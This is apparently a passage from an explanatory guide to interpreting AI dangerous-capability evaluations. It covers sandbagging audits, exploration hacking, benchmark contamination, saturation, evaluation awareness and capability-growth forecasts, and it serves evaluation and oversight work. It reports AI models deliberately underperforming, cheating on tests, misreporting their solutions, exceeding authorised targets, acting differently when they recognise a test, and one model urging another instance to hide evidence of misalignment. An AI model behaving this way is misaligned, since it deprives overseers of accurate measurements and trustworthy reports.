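Both approaches assume that the model performs as well as it can. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether experts could detect sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It identified one sandbagging model, missed the other and wrongly flagged the three normal models.

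The second team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. It still classified only two of the five correctly, but training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored every sandbagging model to full performance. Some honest models improved too, so the team couldn't use improvement to identify the sandbagging ones. This matters little to someone who only needs a capability score. Demonstrations from tests on which the models had not been underperforming didn't work.

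Taylor and colleagues caution that a model locked with a password may be easier to unlock than one that holds back for its own reasons. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes how a model of the second kind might resist reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. If the model never tries the successful approach, training has nothing to strengthen. The paper studies this in a simulation of OpenAI's biology set-up for gpt-oss.

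Recent tests of real models have found little sign of sandbagging. METR examined 81 transcripts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in which the model's reasoning was visible. An automated monitor flagged seven, and human reviewers judged them all to be false alarms. The monitor had earlier caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. METR thinks sandbagging was unlikely but calls its evidence weak, partly because the model could probably detect that it was being tested.

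Anthropic searched a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6 for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. It argues that a sandbagging model would probably mention it at some point in its reasoning. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi doubts that this will hold for the models where it matters most.

GPT-5.6 Sol provides some evidence to the contrary. Its cheating raised its scores, so it was not deliberately underperforming, but OpenAI also reported that the model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR was partly reassured that OpenAI had caught such open misbehaviour, and would worry more if a later model showed much less of it. For models up to 2026, a poor test set-up is still more likely than deliberate underperformance to explain a low score. That judgement relies heavily on the models' visible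 reasoning, so it will become less reliable if models learn to keep their intentions out of that reasoning.

### Open weights

If a new test of an open-weight model gives a bad result, the developer can't restore the old safety margin, because it can't repair or recall the copies people have downloaded. Anyone with a copy can also keep training it, so the relevant elicitation gap includes any capabilities people add to the model in the years after release.

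Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a recent example. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American government institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only a selection of their tests because of how the model was hosted, and they do not report training it further.

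Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, while the top US models averaged 76% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, but the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. On "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

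TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released the weights. The one completed attack will therefore remain relevant as long as people keep copies of Kimi K3. It shows that the model, given initial access, can take over a small, weakly secured network, at least when nobody is defending it.

The 0 out of 41 result is much less durable. Even without further improvement, a model with a true success rate of 7% would fail all 41 such tasks about 5% of the time. Since late July, anyone with enough hardware has also been able to improve the tested model. The gpt-oss study gives some reason to expect that further training would add little, but it studied a weaker model that had been trained differently.

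Moonshot's next model is a better guide to what more training can do. The company announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and said it had reduced the model's offensive cyber capabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which used substantially more compute. Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before publishing the weights. This suggests that the extra training had made the model better at hacking, or that Moonshot feared it had. Someone else with similar resources could train Kimi K3 further without reducing that ability.

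The claimed reduction is also a claim about what the model can't do, and testers should treat it like any other such claim. Taylor and colleagues warn that shallow attempts to remove an ability can leave it in place but hidden. Removing material before training may not help much either. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, and the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose data had not been cut in the same way. A good way to test Kimi K3.1 Pro would be to train it on exploit tasks and measure how quickly the ability returned. Moonshot promised the weights by 4 November, and Maier points out that until it published them, nobody outside the company could check its figures.

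## Check whether the test still measures what it did

Even if a reader has accounted for Heron's version, safeguards, tools and testers, the 20 simulated networks may no longer be a good test. Walkthroughs of the networks may have ended up in newer models' training data (contamination). Newer models may break into all 20, leaving scores no room to rise (saturation). Or models may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently from how they would in real use (evaluation awareness).

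Contamination usually inflates ability scores, as with the Heron walkthroughs, but on a test of safeguards it can make a model look safer than it is if the model has trained on the exact prompts and the approved refusals. Saturation hides further growth in ability. Evaluation awareness can make a model's behaviour look better than it is, although six models that OpenAI studied in 2026 did worse on safety tests than in real use.

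### How answers reach a model

Many tests consist of public material from the start. In SWE-bench, a programming test from 2023, a model has to fix bugs reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A fix counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden checks. But the programmers' original fixes are public, and many AI developers train their models on the same projects, so a model may have already seen the solution in training.

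A model with web access can also find answers during the test. BrowseComp, for example, tests how well models find obscure information online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that BrowseComp answers have leaked through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, and that models come across them in search results. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers, so encryption is weak protection against a model that can find the key. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, says the evaluation company Scale AI also caught models using search tools to look up benchmark answers.

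Testers can cut off web access, but real attackers have it, so the result would be less relevant to real attacks. Writing tasks whose answers aren't online is usually better.

Overstating one model's dangerous ability can make another model look safer than it is. If contamination has inflated the score of a rival's model, a developer that judges releases by marginal risk will underestimate the danger its own new model adds.

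### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench that OpenAI released in August 2024. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. The test was relevant to safety as well as marketing. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that a model's ability to complete software tasks on its own was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy in the company's safety framework.

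Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Many of the hidden checks rejected correct solutions. One required a specific function name that the bug report never mentioned.

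That is 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the whole test. A model that solved all the sound tasks and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, so 80.9% was already close to the highest score a model could legitimately reach. Much of the apparent slowdown in ability was probably due to this limit.

Contamination helped models get past that limit. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter, "edit_only", that the task description did not specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software. So the flawed checks lowered scores while contamination raised them, and the total score doesn't show the size of either effect.

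To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the official fix and 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details from memory. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or fixes. When given only a task's ID number, Gemini reproduced the new code and the line numbers where it belonged. In cases of strong contamination, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

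A successful probe of this kind is strong evidence that the model has seen the material, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that it hasn't, because a model can learn from a fix without being able to recite it. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so nobody can use the probe to correct old scores.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another test, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found much less contamination. After OpenAI audited that test too, its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted the recommendation. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If so, sound tasks could account for at most about 70 points of that score, and at least about 10 points came from broken ones. One reason models could pass broken tasks is that some checks accepted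 incomplete fixes. Human reviewers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the tasks.

### How to detect contamination

The most informative check is to write fresh questions that match the old ones and compare the scores. OpenAI did this in 2026 with ExploitBench, the hacking test based on known vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%, and OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old vulnerabilities might have affected the result. It therefore built a new version from 20 serious vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports these scores:

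| Model | ExploitBench | New version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% (11.5% when it hit fewer of the test's limits) |

With only 20 vulnerabilities, chance could move Astra's 39% by about 20 points in either direction, which is far too little to explain the drop. Contamination could explain it, but some of the new vulnerabilities may also be impossible to exploit fully under the test's rules. If only half of the new ones are exploitable, Astra achieved nearly 80% of what was possible. The newer versions of Chrome may also be harder to attack.

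The scoring probably differs too. Kimi K3 got 32% on the old version without ever running code of its choice, so the old scoring must give partial credit. OpenAI's new version measures how often a model achieves code execution. The difference would exaggerate Sol's drop, but it should matter less for Astra, because a perfect score includes no partial credit.

Testers could separate contamination from difficulty by giving both versions to a model that finished training before any of the vulnerabilities became public. Any drop in that model's score would be due to difficulty or scoring, so

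contamination effect ≈ (drop for the suspect model) − (drop for the unexposed model)

Astra's score dropped by 61 points. If an unexposed model's score dropped by 40 points, contamination would account for roughly 21 points of Astra's drop. This comparison requires an unexposed model that can score well on the old version, and older models often can't.

Whatever the explanation, the new version gives a better comparison of the two models. Astra scored 1.3 times as high as Sol on the old version and more than three times as high on the new one. During the new test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which it can't have memorised. OpenAI classed Astra's hacking ability as "Critical" under its safety framework, and expert assessments supported this, finding that Astra could break into hardened browsers. The lower score is therefore no reason to think Astra is safe.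 The new version will also become outdated, because developers may train later models on write-ups of the same 20 vulnerabilities.

Adding a canary string is a precaution that takes less work. Test authors put a unique, meaningless string of characters in every file so that developers can remove any document containing it from their training data. If a model can complete the string from memory, its training data probably included one of the files, though it may instead have included a harmless page that quotes the string. Anthropic put a canary string in its own post about BrowseComp because a discussion of a test can also leak material. This method misses copies without the string, such as a blog post that paraphrases a question, and it depends on developers filtering their data.

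Keeping test questions private prevents most leaks. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes a benchmark of 48 very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to 28 of the problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI keeps the other 20 private. Models may search the web during the test because the problems aren't online.

This split lets testers check for contamination by comparing scores on the two sets. In two runs combined, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the held-out problems (25%) and three of those OpenAI could see (11%). Contamination would produce the opposite pattern, but eight solved problems are too few to rule it out. The check can't detect leaks that happen when testers send the questions to a company's servers. Keeping questions private also prevents outsiders from inspecting them for flaws like the ones OpenAI found in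 SWE-bench Verified.

### When models reach the top of the scale

Keeping a test's problems secret doesn't stop models from approaching the maximum score. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. That score matches 40 correct answers out of 41, so the revised test probably has fewer problems than the original. The two scores therefore aren't exactly comparable, but the rise is far too large for the revision to explain. The next model can gain only 2.4 points, however much better it is.

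The same thing has happened to tests of dangerous abilities. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a warning in Stanford's AI Index that evaluations meant to stay hard for years are "saturated in months". David Slater, a co-founder of Armadin, which sells AI-driven attack testing, said that his company's agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. He has a commercial interest in that claim, but the UK institute has had similar trouble with its own private tasks.

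AISI calculates a model's time horizon on its suite of hacking tasks by finding the task length at which the model's success rate falls to, say, 80%. If the model also solves the longest tasks, its success rate never falls that far and the time horizon can't be calculated. AISI reports that this now happens with the best models without its cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

Even with the cap, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that take a human eight hours or more, on every attempt. AISI's estimates for the best models therefore have very wide upper error bars. The lower end is uncertain too, because a model that could solve only 61% of all tasks this long would still have a 5% chance of solving six chosen at random. AISI also timed human experts on only a few of those six tasks and estimated how long the others would take.

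A capped horizon measures what a model can do cheaply. Estimating what a well-funded attacker could do requires a harder test.

A near-perfect score is still good evidence that a model has the tested abilities. But it does little to show that the model is no more dangerous than its predecessor, even if both scored the same. If Heron and its successor both broke into all 20 networks, the successor might be able to break into much better defended ones, and the test would not reveal it.

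### A new test changes old results

The usual remedy for saturation is to add harder tasks, as METR did in January 2026. It added 73 tasks to its suite of software tasks and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228. It also changed the description or the estimated human time of 53 others, often because a task had been confusing or easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take a human at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only 5 of those. At the same time, it moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI.

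METR then re-estimated the time horizons of models it had already tested. These are the estimates, in minutes, for tasks that the model completes half of the time:

| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
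| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, not to any change in the models. The move to Inspect had a smaller effect. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria than in Inspect, but the differences on the new tasks were very small.

METR points out that the new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals. The only exception in the table is GPT-4 (version 1106), whose old interval ran from 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. But changes within the intervals can still matter when a reader compares models. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as that of GPT-4 (version 1106) on the old suite and 59 times as long on the new one. The choice of tasks therefore also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving.

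Changing the test suite can also affect a safety decision. Suppose a developer had set its danger threshold at a time horizon of three hours. GPT-5 would have been 42 minutes below the threshold on the old suite and 34 minutes above it on the new one. METR considers the new suite better overall, so the new figure is probably more accurate. A developer that changes its test should check whether its threshold still makes sense, because it may have chosen that threshold with the old tasks in mind.

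METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models with old estimates. Of the other 19, some were no longer publicly available, some, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and some had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. For models that providers have withdrawn, the old estimate is the only one outsiders will ever have, so they can't tell whether a new one would have been higher, as it was for GPT-5, or lower, as it was for GPT-4.

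Heron's developer could reduce this problem by running the current Heron on any new networks while that version is still available. Readers would then have at least one system with scores on both tests and could judge how much of a later change came from the test. METR took this approach when it ran the new tasks on one version of GPT-4 and on o1-preview before those models were withdrawn, although it had to use the old software.

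Even the larger suite soon had too few hard tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. METR's David Rein warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy". A reader who compared only the central estimates for two such models could easily rank them wrongly.

### Models that cheat on the test

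METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 had both problems, because the model was near the top of the scale and cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden test suite.

The model's time horizon ranges from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counts attempts in which the model cheated. Each method has a bias. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives an interval of 5 to 40 hours. This may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve those tasks properly. Counting cheating as success rewards something other than the skill the test is meant to measure. Discarding those attempts left METR with no data for several of the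 long tasks that would have been most informative.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it relied on other evidence. Further benchmark scores from OpenAI, along with the long-term trend, suggested that the model was not far ahead of other leading models. This inference is reasonable, but it depends partly on tests that METR did not run. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR states that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

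METR thinks that the prompts in its scaffold and the exact task instructions also influenced how often models cheated, so a cheating rate measured in one setup may not apply to another.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. In one of OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Before treating such a drop as an improvement in behaviour, a reader should consider whether the newer model had only become better at recognising the test.

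### Models that recognise the test

Leading models often comment on being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about the test environment. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, noted in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them and may give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a summary of a December report in The Decoder.

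The simplest measure of a model's awareness of a test is how often its reasoning mentions the test, but this can mislead. Forkast, a news site, reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found such mentions in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% from a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been less aware of the test, or it may have noticed just as often and written about it less. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so a low rate of mentions may become even less informative.

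Anthropic also looks for evaluation awareness in a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of behavioural tests. In 43% of the transcripts, the signs of awareness were connected to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Anthropic models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't adjust the other results to account for it.

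Some evidence suggests that models look safer when they recognise that they are being tested. In 2025 OpenAI trained its o3 and o4-mini models to reason about a set of rules against scheming before they acted. Covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, but OpenAI cautioned that the models might also have become better at recognising tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment from the same project in which covert behaviour increased when researchers removed the reasoning about being tested. So at least part of the good behaviour depended on the model's belief that it was in a test, although the talk doesn't imply that the whole improvement did.

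OpenAI's more recent study complicates this. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents acted in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. During long tasks, the agents had to decide how to respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests than in real use. A developer that relied only on these tests would have underestimated its models' safety.

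Hsu and Arnesen suggest that the models misunderstood what the tests were for. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated an incorrect purpose in their reasoning. For instance, an agent that thinks a test measures persistence might bypass a restriction it would respect in ordinary work. Hsu and Arnesen checked this by varying what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose substantially raised its success rate, and telling it an incorrect one substantially lowered it.

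The experiment is better evidence than the comparison with real use, because test situations are hard to match exactly with real ones. If the tests were harder than real use, the models would have done worse on them whether or not they knew they were being tested. But a difference in difficulty can't explain why the results changed when the same test was given with a different stated purpose.

An experiment on Anthropic's models fits Hsu and Arnesen's findings quite well, although it seems at first to contradict them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which models tend to cheat and added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. The result fits because the line revealed both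 that the model was being tested and that the test was about behaviour, which is close to telling it the correct purpose.

The experiment was quick and used a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. But other observations in the post point in the same direction. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated on most of peralice's test environments, which contain deliberate temptations, yet it did cheat on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. It also misreported some of its solutions so convincingly that peralice at first thought the graders were wrong. In the post, peralice estimates that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Claude Opus 5.5, despite cheating only about a third as often on the benchmark.

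This is also a good reason to be cautious about GPT-6 Astra's 0%. OpenAI tested the model on tasks that were difficult or impossible to complete within the rules, and a capable model might well guess the purpose of such a test. The drop from 48% may still be mostly real, since OpenAI reports improvements on several other behavioural tests. To find out, OpenAI could vary the stated purpose of the test, as Hsu and Arnesen did, and check whether the score stays at zero. It could also compare the result with how often Astra exceeds its authority in real use. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use directly. If it publishes that figure alongside each behavioural result, readers will know which way to adjust the score.

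## Estimate how long the safety margin lasts

A result can pass every check so far and still have little time left, because Heron's developer and its rivals are already training the next models. If ability grows at a fairly steady rate, a reader can estimate when those models will reach the danger level:

time left = doubling time × log₂(danger level / measured level)

The doubling time is how long the best models take to double their measured ability, and the logarithm is the number of doublings that fit into the safety margin.

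This formula estimates how long claims about a developer's next models or the whole field, such as "no model on the market can do this", will stay valid. It doesn't apply to a single frozen model like Heron, which gets more dangerous only when people give it larger budgets, better tools or better elicitation.

### A worked example

The formula needs a measure that can keep doubling, and time horizon is the usual choice. In November 2025, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

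METR said that a time horizon of 20 hours would still be too short for the catastrophes it was assessing. It did not name a danger level, so 20 hours can serve as a cautious stand-in for one. The time horizon would have to grow by a factor of 7.4, or 2.9 doublings, to get from 2 hours 42 minutes to 20 hours.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found a doubling time of about 7 months in the paper that introduced METR's measure. In November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated it at 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

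| Starting point | Doublings to 20 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes (bottom of the interval) | 4.0 | 14 months | 28 months |
| 2 hours 42 minutes (central estimate) | 2.9 | 10 months | 20 months |
| 5 hours 50 minutes (top of the interval) | 1.8 | 6 months | 12 months |

Uncertainty about the model's starting point matters at least as much as uncertainty about the pace. Publishing only the central estimate and one doubling time hides most of this range. If underestimating the danger is the worse mistake, the figure to plan around is 6 months.

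Heron's result is a success rate, which can't keep doubling, so doublings in time horizon have to be converted into changes in the odds of success. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an 80% time horizon of about 30 minutes, 5.4 times shorter than its 50% horizon. Its odds of success therefore rose from 1:1 to 4:1 when task length was halved about 2.4 times. A model with twice the time horizon should do about as well on a given task as the old model did on one half as long, so each doubling multiplies the odds of success by roughly 1.8.

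Heron's 5% success rate is odds of 1 to 19, and the 20% danger threshold is odds of 1 to 4. This 4.75-fold increase corresponds to about 2.7 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, a successor to Heron would reach the threshold in about 10 months, provided that success on simulated networks falls off with difficulty as it does on METR's software tasks. The developer could check that assumption if it recorded how long each network takes a human expert.

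### METR's six-month projection

METR used a more careful version of this calculation in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It considered two dangers: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and "rogue replication", in which AI systems acquire and keep the resources to run independently of humans. METR concluded that if trends held, OpenAI's models would pose a low risk of either for the next six months.

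METR made the projection with a bootstrap, which means it randomly resampled the data many times. For each resample, it estimated the model's time horizon and how fast the time horizons of OpenAI's models were growing, then extended the trend into the future. It started the trend 60 days before the model's release date, because OpenAI might already have been using equally capable models internally. METR chose the 60-day figure before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject, and says that confidential information it received later supported its overall conclusion. For each future date, METR took the time horizon that 97.5% of the resamples stayed below, which was 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026.

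METR thought that most other reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours, and a rough calculation supports this. Starting from the top of the confidence interval, adding the 60 days and doubling every four months (the faster of the two trends METR was considering) gives about 19 hours by mid-April. The bootstrap gives a lower figure because it varies the starting point and the pace together, whereas this calculation combines pessimistic assumptions.

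METR also had to argue that 20 hours was safe. Agents at that level would still fail half the time at tasks like writing an efficient solver for a complicated version of tic-tac-toe. Speeding up research tenfold would require nearly full automation, because checking and understanding AI-written code probably takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all five attempts at each of two software projects that METR thinks would take a person more than 20 hours.

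The claim explicitly assumed no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough and no especially large increase in computing power. It also did not cover misuse, or sabotage by models working inside an AI company. METR noted that it had been making such projections for only about eight months.

### What METR measured by April 2026

For OpenAI's models, the projection held as far as anyone can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running log of its measurements, added GPT-5.4 on 10 April. Smith reports on the news site gentic.news that the model's time horizon is about 5.7 hours if METR counts attempts to game the test as failures, and 13 hours if it counts them as successes. Both are below 13 hours 25 minutes, though the second only just.

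METR had moved to a revised set of tasks in January, which raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had gained as much, the same projection would have given an upper bound of about 21 hours, so GPT-5.4 was probably further below the bound than it looks. The larger problem is that the comparison leaves out OpenAI's strongest model of the period, GPT-5.5, because METR's log has no figure for it. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month and did much better than expected on the UK institute's hacking tests.

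Other developers were ahead. METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May, a month after its announcement. By April, then, the OpenAI figure was not a limit for the whole field, at least on the revised test, though METR had made no claim about Anthropic.

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so its revised test could not have shown when a model passed 20 hours. The older test was even more limited. METR constructed a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task, and it scored only about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven suspect tasks. Before choosing a danger level, testers should check that their test can measure a model that reaches it.

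### A forecast that changed within two months

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made a similar projection for the whole field and soon withdrew it. On 14 January 2026, she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 5 hours. If the longest horizon doubled a little less than twice a year, it would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. She added a few hours in case the recent, faster pace continued.

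On 5 March, after the measurement of Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026) raised her estimate to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She did not take the measured 12 hours literally, since the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. (At 3.6 months per doubling, that interval covers 13 months of progress.) She gave more weight to the results on individual tasks. Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than 8 hours. It seemed implausible to her that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

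Cotra's revised forecast may turn out less accurate than her original. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, which is well inside her first range and far below 100 hours. But her forecast was about tasks like those in the old set, and METR may have chosen new tasks that are harder than old ones of the same length.

Results from the two sets of tasks also can't be combined to calculate a doubling time, which has to come from models that took the same test. An increase from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would imply a doubling time of nearly 8 months, more than twice METR's own estimate.

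### How estimates of the pace have aged

Estimates of the doubling time also go out of date. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that it was 135 days for software tasks that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Using revised tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The old tasks had given 165 and 109 days for the same periods, so part of the apparent acceleration came from the change in tasks.

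For hacking, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. The second estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. The last column below applies each estimate to the 2.9 doublings from the worked example.

| Estimate made in | Tasks and period | Doubling time | Time for 2.9 doublings |
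|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Software, since 2019 | 7 months | 20 months |
| August 2025 | Software, 2025 only | 4.4 months | 13 months |
| November 2025 | Hacking | 8 months | 23 months |
| January 2026 | Software, since 2023 | 4.3 months | 12 months |
| January 2026 | Software, since 2024 | 2.9 months | 8 months |
| February 2026 | Hacking, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 14 months |
| November 2026 | Mostly software | 3.6 months | 10 months |

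If someone had estimated in November 2025 how long a claim about a system's hacking ability would stay valid, they would have had to cut the remaining time by two fifths three months later, even with no new result for that system. Data from a short, recent period show a change of pace sooner but cover fewer models, so it makes sense to calculate the time left with both a long-run and a recent rate.

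There are arguments for expecting the pace to change again, in either direction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its main finding as that progress is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't examine this closely, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

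*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning and could not keep doing so once it took up a sizable share of their computing budget. Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months. METR's figure for November 2026 was the same, so the slowdown had not appeared by then.

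*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much METR's results depend on treating human completion times as exactly known. Allowing for errors in those times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error could make the time horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or over 4 months at the current pace. This error matters if the danger level is set in hours of real expert work, but cancels out if it is a score on the same test.

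Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether every doubling of the time horizon is equally difficult. Among METR's 228 tasks, those that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take 2 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a time horizon of about 6 minutes, so even METR's figure for models since 2024 includes some of the easier range. That figure may overstate how fast the time horizon doubles for models that can already do tasks several hours long.

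### When a claim depends on restricted access

Some safety claims depend on limiting who can use a model's dangerous ability. For example, a developer might argue that only vetted customers have access to its best hacking model. That argument weakens once anyone can download an equally good model, so the relevant duration is how long open-weight models take to match closed ones.

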